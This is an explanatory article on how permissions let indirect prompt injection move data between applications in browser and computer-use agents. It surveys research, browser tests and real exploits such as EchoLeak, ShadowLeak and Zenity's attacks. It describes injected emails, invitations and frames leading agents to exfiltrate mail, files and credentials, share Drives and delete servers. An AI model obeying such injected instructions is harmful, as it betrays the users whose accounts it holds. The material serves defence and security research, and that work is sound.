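# Computer-use agents: how far permissions let injected instructions move data between applications

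## What is a computer-use agent, and how can a web page give it orders?

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software for a user by reading screens or pages and then clicking, typing or calling tools. If a user asks it to fill in an expense form or sort a week's mail, it works in the same applications the user would have used, often through the same accounts. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works inside a web browser, often in the user's logged-in sessions. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and Google has built its Gemini model into Chrome.

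Much of what these agents read is written by strangers, and an agent may carry out a stranger's instructions using the user's accounts. An injected instruction is text that a third party places in content the agent reads and that the agent treats as an order. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering, which means attacks that work by misleading someone, and attributes it to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

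### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To operate software, it needs a second program, often called a harness, that turns its requests into clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a five-step cycle. The developer's program sends the model a task, checks the reply for requested actions, runs them in order, captures the new state of the screen and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls this repetition without user input the "agent loop". Google's *Computer Use* documentation describes the same loop, which ends when the task is complete, an error occurs or something terminates the process.

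In the simplest case, the user sends one message at the start, and everything that enters the loop afterwards comes from the software the agent is looking at. A task of twenty steps may therefore contain one message from the user and twenty observations of pages that other people wrote. The model can also ask the harness for several actions in a single reply, such as clicking a box, typing into it and pressing Enter, which Anthropic notes can complete a multistep action within one turn.

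An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as text built from the page's structure, or as both. Given a screenshot, the model answers with coordinates, as in "click at this pixel". The text version relies on how a browser stores a page, which is as a tree of elements such as headings, links and text boxes. The browser also keeps a simplified version, the accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind users rely on. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can convert the accessibility tree into lines of text that give every element a reference number, so the model can select element 2 without finding it in a picture. Reading the tree often costs less than processing a screenshot, but the agent needs a screenshot for content the tree does not describe, such as embedded video or frames that belong to another site. Anthropic's separate tool for whole desktops uses only screenshots.

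The choice affects how much an agent can read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Every agent could read parts of the main page that the user had scrolled out of view. Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas (in the mode that lets it act) could also read a password that the screen displayed only as dots, so they had access to more than the visible image. All of the agents saw the personalised pages that a logged-in user sees, although Atlas in that mode first needed the user to switch on a setting.

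Neither way of reading a page separates information from instructions. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's, and OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, page text, PDFs, emails and chats as untrusted.

### Why page text can become an order

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the pages the agent has fetched and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers label each part with its role, such as "user" or "tool", to keep the parts distinct. A "tool" label is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but should never obey instructions in it. Anthropic's interface returns a page's contents to the model in a message with the role "user", inside a block that marks them as a tool result.

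Such labels protect the user only to the extent that the model tracks them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) conclude in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models do not reliably track where text came from. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, they found that the model could represent text under a tool label as though the user had written it. Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger.

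SQL injection is an earlier example of this kind of problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query, which the database runs. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents to the database separately so that it never treats them as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix. The argument is that a database treats instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer its user's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these methods add a distinction that the model does not inherently make.

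This reasoning is based on design and doesn't measure how often a given model will fail, which also depends on training. Anthropic trains its models to resist injected instructions and scans tool results for signs of them, but still states in its documentation that Claude "sometimes follows instructions found in page content" when they conflict with the user's.

The first systematic account of the problem, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), came before most of these products existed. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches outside material, an attacker needs no access to the application and can leave text where it will find it. They classified the possible entry points, including public pages that a search turns up,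 emails sent to an assistant, and snippets that a user copies from a website and pastes in. They also classified the possible harms, from data theft and fraud to messages that spread from one mailbox to the next. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves, which showed that the attack was feasible but did not establish how often it would work. They also anticipated personal assistants that could read email, access personal data and send messages, and a computer-use agent in a logged-in browser can now do all of this.

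### A supplier's page and a contract

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The user is also logged in to a mail account and an online file store that holds a contract. Someone who can add text to the supplier's page has added an instruction for agents to send the contract to an outside address. The user wants only the summary and doesn't know the instruction is there.

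When the agent loads the page, the model receives the product information and the instruction in the same stream of text. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the agent goes on to open the file store, find the contract, open the mail account and send the document. The file store and the mail service accept these requests because they arrive through the user's own sessions, so the agent doesn't need to break into anything.

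A permission here is the technical ability to read, change or send something, whether or not the task needs it. Summarising the page requires permission only to read that page, but this agent can also read files and send mail because nobody withheld those permissions when the user started it. OpenAI's developer guide uses the word to mean consent, and tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count. The attack depends on the agent being technically able to send the contract without that consent.

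Sending the contract would be exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a recipient the user did not authorise. The source is where the private data comes from, here the file store, and the destination is where the agent writes or sends it, here the outside address. The supplier's page is where the instruction entered, and is neither the source nor the destination.

### The barrier that browsers already have

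Browsers have long had to display pages from untrusted sources, and they do it by keeping sites apart. They separate sites by origin, which the internet standard *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. The scheme is the "http" or "https" at the front, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of that site have different origins, as do a company's mail and file services if they run under different host names.

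The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts, the small programs a page runs in the visitor's browser, from reading data of another origin. According to *Same Origin Policy* by the W3C, the web's main standards body, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones. If someone has their bank's site and a malicious page open in neighbouring tabs, the malicious page cannot read their balance.

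Barth's standard generally forbids one origin to read from another but permits it to send, within limits on format, because a browser that blocked all requests between sites would stop people from following links. The policy therefore protects data mainly by restricting reading. A script on the supplier's page may contact outside servers, but it cannot open the contract in the file store, so it has nothing valuable to send them.

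An agent can carry data past the same-origin policy because it reads pages as the user, not as a script belonging to one origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how an agent reads data on one page, keeps it in the interaction history, and later writes it into a page of a different origin. The data moves between origins without any script reading across them. Browsers differ widely in how much of this they allow.

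### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

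The customer had no licence to write to that directory, but the compiler had one for a different purpose. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when the company added the licence. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed the problem, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some customers might have good reason to write to that directory. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and with that capability alone the compiler could write only to that file.

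In the supplier example, the agent is the deputy, the user's open sessions are the licence, and whoever wrote the instruction is the customer who typed in a file name. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure in a milder setting, where a seller's text steers an assistant towards recommending the seller's product. The seller has the right to publish a product description but no resulting authority over somebody else's agent, and the text redirects the permissions the assistant already has without adding any.

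The programmers of a compiler can separate the code that writes statistics from the code that writes debugging output and give each the right authority, but this fix does not work inside a language model. The user's request and the page's text have already mixed by the time the model produces an action, and nothing in the action shows which one prompted it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Developers can still apply Hardy's approach outside the model, by using the harness or the browser to limit which files and accounts are available for a given task.

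### Will it obey, and what can it reach?

The contract leaves the file store only if the model follows the page's instructions and the agent can both read the contract and send it out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same two conditions in security engineering terms, as a way for an attacker to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The probability of a leak is the probability that the model follows the instructions multiplied by the probability that the agent can then complete the transfer. An agent that can open only the supplier's page cannot leak the contract, even if the model follows every injected instruction. Giving an agent all of its user's permissions would be safe if the model never followed such instructions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection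 at the level of the model is impossible.

An injected instruction works only if the model obeys it and the agent has the access needed to carry it out. Obedience varies with the model, the wording and the attempt, while access depends on how someone built and configured the agent. When an attack fails, it can be hard to tell from outside which condition was missing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked agents to do what a test page instructed, and neither Claude for Chrome nor Firefox's AI mode did so. Claude for Chrome could type into pages and run code in them, but declined because of its training. Firefox's agent received the page's text when the user pressed a button and appeared to have no means of acting on the page. A test that counted only completed attacks would give both the same score, though a more persuasive instruction might have worked on Claude for Chrome and would not have given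 Firefox's agent any way to act.

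## Which permissions let data leave, and which do current agents hold?

An agent that obeys an injected instruction can leak private data only if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed these three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Exposure to untrusted content matters because it is how an attacker's instructions reach the agent.

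One tool can meet several of these conditions. Access to email gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code and publish proposed changes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools from different suppliers to one model, makes it easy for users to combine tools that together meet all three conditions without noticing. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed reported attacks on their own products by blocking the route by which data left, but they cannot do that for tools that users combine themselves.

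Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. A session ends when the model restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

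Meta's example is an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that reads an inbox and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. To prevent this, the developer could let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, run it without any real data, or require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients. An agent may also change its combination of permissions partway through a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected instruction would still be in its context then, but the agent could not send the data out.

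The main difference between the two lists is "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a file or altering a setting. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft. In a later update to the post, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe", although an agent can do damage without seeing anything private. The broader wording also covers exfiltration that involves no message, such as when an agent changes a file's permissions so that an outsider can read it.

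Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, follows the movement of data instead of listing abilities. Trail of Bits, a security firm, divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones:

- the chat context, meaning the conversation and the agent's local state
- third-party servers, chiefly those that run the model
- browsing origins, with each site the user visits as a separate zone
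- the external network, which includes sites and documents under an attacker's control

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and the firm names four kinds of unsafe movement. "Injection" brings an outsider's text into the chat, and "context in" brings in private data from the user's sites. "Context out" sends material from the chat to the external network, and "reverse context in" sends it back into the user's own sites. With injection alone, an attacker can plant false information in an answer. With injection and context out, the attacker can also take the contents of the conversation. Injection, context out and context in together form Willison's trifecta, which also lets the attacker take data from any site where the user is logged in.

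The trifecta has no counterpart to "reverse context in". In one demonstration, a malicious page caused the agent to log the user into an attacker's account. The agent sent no private data, but the user might later type some into that account. The zones also show a transfer that needs no attacker, because the model's provider receives private pages whenever the agent reads them. If the user has agreed to this, the provider is an authorised recipient and the transfer is not exfiltration. Trail of Bits demonstrated its attacks on several real browsers but did not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

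### Six routes in the supplier example

The agent in the supplier example can read the supplier's page, the mail account and the file store. Suppose it can write to two of them, by filling in the supplier's contact form and by sending mail, and can't open any other address. Pairing every source with every destination gives 3 × 2 = 6 routes.

| Source | Destination | Different origins? | Could private data reach an outsider? |
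|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Supplier | No | No, the page is public |
| Supplier | Mail | Yes | No, the page is public |
| Mail | Supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Mail | Mail | No | Yes |
| Files | Supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Files | Mail | Yes | Yes |

Four routes could leak private data, and three of them run between different origins. A rule against all transfers between origins would stop those three but miss the fourth, which runs from mail to mail. It would also block the one route between origins that could not leak private data, in which the agent mails the supplier's public prices to a colleague.

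Copying data from one email to another stays within one origin, so the browser has no boundary to enforce, yet the data can be sent to any email address. Email-Bot's hypothetical leak works this way, and Trail of Bits demonstrated a real equivalent on Instagram. The instruction arrived in a direct message, which the agent read when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message. The agent then used the user's session to collect contact names or snippets of other messages. These could leave through a request to an outside address or, if the agent could operate the page, through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits warns that the same type of attack can affect any site that displays content from other users, including Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub.

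An agent that can read *r* sites and also write to *w* of them has *r* × *w* routes, of which *w* × (*r* − 1) cross origins. If the agent in the example could also share documents from the file store, it would have nine routes, six of them between origins. Adding a read-only calendar to the original example instead would raise the number of routes from six to eight.

### What each permission contributes

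Logged-in sessions have the widest reach. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines a session as the browser state that authenticates the agent's requests as the user at every site where the user is signed in. That state includes cookies, small pieces of data that a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reuse these cookies when the agent opens a page, which let an instruction on one site take data from another. Some products hide passwords from the model, but the agent can still read anything the session gives access to.

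An agent can see content from several origins through embedded frames and other tabs. A frame is a page displayed inside another page, such as an advertisement in a news article. Either the outer page or the frame may be hostile while the other contains private data. Agents that work from screenshots can also collect material the task does not require. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation.

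Reading mail and sending mail are separate permissions, and developers can divide sending further. If an agent can reply only to known contacts, an attacker can have it send data only to those contacts. If it can start a new message to anyone, the attacker can choose any recipient. Limits on sending don't affect what strangers can put into the inbox.

File stores are mainly sources of data, but sharing makes them destinations too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists emails, files and account settings among the things the agent can reach once a user signs it into websites or enables apps. It also lists file sharing among the actions the agent can take. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* says that when a user shares a Google Docs tab, Gemini may use the user's account to consult the entire document, including parts that aren't on screen. Web pages normally can't reach files on the user's own computer,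 so an agent needs an upload function or control of the desktop to get at them. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists Screen Recording and Accessibility among the macOS permissions for its desktop agent. These let a program see the screen and operate other programs.

Permission to open web pages also lets an agent send data, because opening a page sends a request to the site's server, and the address in that request can contain information. Willison adds that loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, can have the same effect. If the agent in the supplier example could open any address, an attacker would not need the contact form or the mailbox, and the count of six would no longer be a limit. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant with access to private data should open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that the agent has constructed.

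Script execution means running new code inside a page. This code can read and change the page's contents directly, and it acts with the page's authority. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider script execution the most dangerous ability a browser agent might have.

Memory carries material from one task into another. An agent that opens only the supplier's page today may still have details of the contract from yesterday's chat. This complicates the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a session. A developer applying it to an agent with memory would have to treat remembered text as private, untrusted or both, depending on where it came from.

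An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a user asks the agent to summarize a billing update, and text planted on the page containing the update sends the agent to a consent page on another origin. If the agent approved the request there, it would grant access that the user never mentioned.

### What seven browsers did in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested which of these abilities real products used. They compared Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet, each in its latest stable version on macOS. They tested Atlas both as an ordinary chat assistant and in agent mode, where it acts on pages.

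The researchers set up test pages on two domains and gave each page different facts about an invented person called Alice. One page said that Alice liked cats, for example, and a page embedded in it mentioned horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked to find out which pages it had read. They recorded a behaviour if the agent showed it once, and after a failure they repeated the request at least three times in new chats. The results therefore show whether a behaviour occurred, but not how often.

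In the table, "no" means that the agent did not do something in these tests. It does not mean that the agent could not.

| Agent | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed text at the user's request | Ran its own code in pages | Used chat history across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | If the user allowed it | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, chat | No | Through earlier chats | After switching to agent mode | No | Yes |
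| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | If the user allowed it | Yes, in "auto browse" mode | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | If the user allowed it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

Firefox was the clearest case of a technical limit rather than a refusal, because the researchers could see that the text its agent received left out embedded frames. Copilot repeatedly reported no sign of frames in the content it received, which suggests a similar limit, but the researchers could not inspect that content. Atlas in chat mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but later stopped, so its restriction may have come from the model's behaviour.

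In these tests, Copilot could read any open tab but took no action on web pages, so it had access to private data but could not send it by acting on a page. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could both read frames from other origins and type into pages. Claude could also run code because it is a browser extension with access to every site, whereas browser vendors built the other agents into their own products.

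Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft on Atlas in agent mode. They put the injected instruction on a test page that contained a frame from another origin, and the user asked for a summary. Atlas read the frame using its own access to the page and entered the summary into a form on the outer page, which sent it to a server standing in for the attacker's. The theft also worked in reverse, with the instruction in the frame and the private data in the page around it. The researchers consider this second version more worrying because a malicious advertisement could take data from the page that displays it. The first version is limited because modern sites often prevent others from framing their private pages. The injected instruction was simplified, and all the data belonged to the researchers.

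For Gemini in auto browse mode, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the preconditions for the same theft but no working injected instruction, though they did not try to develop sophisticated ones. All three refused the test page's simple instruction, so in practice their protection depended on the model continuing to refuse. SOPBench, the test set in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, has since shown frequent transfers between origins both with and without attacks.

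The same four agents could also take actions on another site if an injected instruction succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated part of this on Claude for Chrome, where text in a frame led Claude to run code that changed the outer page, after Claude asked the user for confirmation and the user agreed. Even without an injected instruction, Atlas, Gemini and Comet could mix facts from different sites in their chat history, so a false telephone number from a fake bank page might later appear as the answer to a genuine question.

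Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what they called "thoughtful responses", and OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end attack by injected instruction. Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. The paper also lists Firefox as not having replied, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's FAQ of 15 April 2026 lists it as both declining the report and not replying. In the paper, they recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. In the FAQ, they advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

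### What has changed since the tests

Atlas, the product on which the researchers demonstrated the theft, has been discontinued. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. These replacements have some permissions that Atlas lacked. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* states that Atlas's agent could not download files, run code in the browser or reach the computer's file system. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the new browser can download files and work across several tabs in one task. It keeps its own cookies, so it does not start with the sessions in the user's ordinary browser.

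The Chrome extension does use those sessions. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, it connects Codex, the company's coding agent, to sites where the user is already signed in. When users install it, Chrome may ask them to accept access to the page debugger, all data on all websites, browsing history from all their signed-in devices, and downloads. Users can also enable uploads from their computer, and Codex can use saved memories if that setting is on. By default, Codex asks before using each new website, but users can turn this off. It asks separately for browsing history, and users can't approve that permanently. These prompts control how Codex may use the access that Chrome has already given the extension.

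OpenAI also expanded its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and can continue after the user's own machine is off. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could open only public pages and could not sign in. It could already combine a public page with information from a connected email account, for instance to track a parcel, so one task could involve both private data and untrusted content. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the addition of sign-in to 25 August. Users type their passwords into a form that the model cannot see, but the later version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* confirms that the login persists for future tasks until it expires. The cloud browser cannot access the tabs, history or cookies on the user's own device.

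OpenAI has also begun to support tools that websites offer directly to agents. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that each tool works only on the page that provides it, although ChatGPT can work across tabs. The restriction therefore doesn't limit where the agent can take information it has read.

Anthropic has changed Claude's access settings since Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it. They used a mode called "Act without asking", which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls "Skip all approvals". The side panel of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, defaults to a different mode, in which Claude reviews each action and blocks any it considers unsafe. Other changes loosen earlier limits. Roesner and Kohlbrenner described banking sites as entirely blocked, but Anthropic now says that Claude asks permission before opening financial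 sites. Claude for Chrome was also the only agent in the study that did not save its chats to the user's account, but side-panel sessions are now saved in a history, and users can reopen them on other devices.

The permissions guide also prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web content, whatever permissions the user grants. Software outside the model cannot check this rule as easily as one that names an operation, such as the guide's ban on purchases.

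In Chrome, auto browse can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the feature works across open tabs, may use data from connected apps such as Google Workspace, and may share personal information with the sites it visits. In the study, Gemini read other tabs only when the user included them. Ordinary chats in Chrome still work roughly that way, sharing the current tab by default and up to ten more if the user chooses. Google's safeguards include asking for confirmation before Gemini sends messages or submits forms, and limiting it to sites relevant to the task. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use the same local browser and may pass names, contact details and files to third parties while acting for the user.

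## What has been shown on real products?

The demonstration on Atlas moved invented facts between test pages. Other researchers have taken emails, documents and local files out of commercial assistants and browser agents. Most of this work comes from security firms, some of which sell protection for AI agents, so a finding is more credible when the product's vendor confirmed or fixed the problem.

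Many of the reports call their attacks "zero-click", which means the victim doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment from the attacker. In most cases, the victim still has to give the agent an ordinary task that leads it to the attacker's text.

### Two assistants with access to mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Like a computer-use agent, it reads strangers' text alongside private data, although it isn't strictly one because it doesn't operate a screen. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let a single email from an outsider make Copilot disclose company data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, the material the system had collected for the model to read.

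In the EchoLeak attack, the data left inside a web address. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) describes a link that sends the data to the attacker's server when someone clicks it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* instead groups EchoLeak with attacks that need no click because they work when the attacker's content, such as an image, loads on the user's screen. Reddy and Gujral's academic case study, *EchoLeak*, found that several safeguards had failed one after another, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions.

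Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and customers didn't need to do anything. Aim Labs published the finding on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft stated that no attacker had reached user data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a product in use; the term does not imply an attack on a real victim.

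ShadowLeak, which the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that collects material and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. In Radware's scenario, a mailbox contained an email from the attacker and a personnel message with an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read both. It then sent the employee's details to the attacker's server by including them in a web address it opened.

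The request came from OpenAI's computers, so nothing appeared on the user's screen and an employer's network monitoring could not have intercepted it. Radware noted that ChatGPT restricted which addresses it would load images from, but found no similar restriction on which pages the agent could open.

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent refused. In some later versions, the agent opened the address but left out the private data. The final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, although Radware does not say how many it ran. The firm expects the same approach to work through other connectors, such as Google Drive and Microsoft Teams, but demonstrated it only on Gmail.

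Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix.

### A calendar invitation and the user's own files

Perplexity's Comet browser could display files from a user's computer on the user's behalf. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, researchers used this ability to copy a file from a user's machine to an outside server.

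Researchers created one Google account for the attacker and another for the victim, and sent a meeting invitation from the first to the second. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, text in the invitation sent the agent to a website the researchers controlled. Further instructions there led it to the computer's file system, where it found and read a file of dummy credentials. It then put the file's contents in a URL on the researchers' server and opened it, which sent them the data. Comet displayed a warning in one run, but only after the data had left, and displayed none in another run that took place in the background.

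Zenity Labs refined the invitation against its own test accounts until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. An attacker could practise the same way and then need only one attempt on the real target. A high success rate in such a demonstration therefore applies to an attack that has already been refined, and is weak evidence of how often a typical injected instruction would succeed.

Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity reproduced it and classed it as critical. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent, but not users, from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Zenity found a way around the fix four days later. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, describes another bypass of the file restriction, which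 Zenity also reported to Perplexity, but gives no date for a fix.

Vendors had usually responded to earlier attacks by blocking the route by which data left. Perplexity instead removed Comet's access to the files, so that it could not send them even if an injected instruction redirected it. The bypasses show that such a limit has to cover every way of naming the same file.

The same kind of invitation could also exploit the password manager 1Password when its browser extension was unlocked. Zenity first read stored credentials, then took over the whole account. According to TechIntelPro's *Zenity discloses PleaseFix flaws in Perplexity Comet*, 1Password agreed that the vulnerability originated in Perplexity's agent.

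### Five browser agents at Black Hat

In August 2026 Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at Black Hat USA, a security conference. The products were Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

The attack on Claude for Chrome crossed the most applications. The user asked Claude to summarize an inbox that contained one malicious email. Zenity reports that Claude sent out the user's Gmail messages, shared their entire Google Drive, and let the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack used the user's logged-in sessions and Claude's ability to run code in web pages. It also worked in the mode where Claude asks the user before acting.

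Sharing the Drive let the attacker open the documents directly. Meta's "change state" condition covers this, but a search of outgoing messages would miss it.

In another of Zenity's attacks, a single click by the user or the agent planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later read as facts about the user. On Atlas, this led the agent to add the attacker to a private GitHub repository, giving them lasting access to its source code. On Edge, the attack leaked the user's browsing history. The false entries remained until the user cleared the history, so the theft could happen during a task unrelated to the page the instruction came from.

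Some other demonstrations caused damage without stealing data. Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account, and Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Comet and Gemini also reached developer tools on the victim's own computer, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

Zenity's overview describes outcomes but not how many attempts they took. Zenity reports disclosing the Claude attack to Anthropic but gives neither Anthropic's response nor a fix date. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the Comet file theft, for which Zenity published each step and Perplexity reproduced the result.

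### Orders that arrive as the user's own

In a few cases the attacker's instructions reached the agent through the channel meant for the user. Researchers at the security firm Koi found that a malicious web page could send Claude for Chrome a request that the extension accepted as the user's, and the user only had to visit the page. According to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, the extension trusted messages from too many web addresses, one of which hosted a flawed component from another company, Arkose Labs. An attacker could have read files in Google Drive, exported the user's chats, sent emails and stolen tokens that give access to Gmail. Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Arkose Labs* dates the report to 26 December 2025 and Anthropic's fix to 15 January 2026.

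In the BragJack demonstration of September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security used a malicious browser extension to take control of AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome. The attack started with the extension already installed by the user. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that the extension could make an agent summarise the user's emails and send the summaries out. Some demonstrations also reached files, sensors and browser data, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). Google and Microsoft issued patches, and the research earned more than $20,000 in bounties.

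In both attacks, the software presented the attacker's requests to the model as the user's, so a model trained to ignore every instruction in web content could still have carried them out. As in the other cases, the attacker gained the use of an agent that could already open the victim's accounts.

### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Where the instruction entered | Permission used | Where the data went | What the user did | Response |
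|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Reading company data | Attacker's server | Nothing beyond normal use | Patch finished May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Reading Gmail and opening web addresses | Attacker's server | Asked for research on the day's emails | Fixed early August 2025 |
| Koi's finding, Claude for Chrome | Malicious web page, posing as the user | Signed-in Google account | Attacker | Visited the page | Fixed 15 January 2026 |
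| PerplexedBrowser, Comet | Calendar invitation | Reading local files and opening web addresses | Attacker's server | Asked Comet to accept a meeting | Second patch confirmed 13 February 2026; later bypass reported |
| Zenity's email attack, Claude for Chrome | Email | Signed-in accounts and running code in pages | Attacker, partly through Drive sharing | Asked for an inbox summary | Reported to Anthropic; Zenity gives no fix date |
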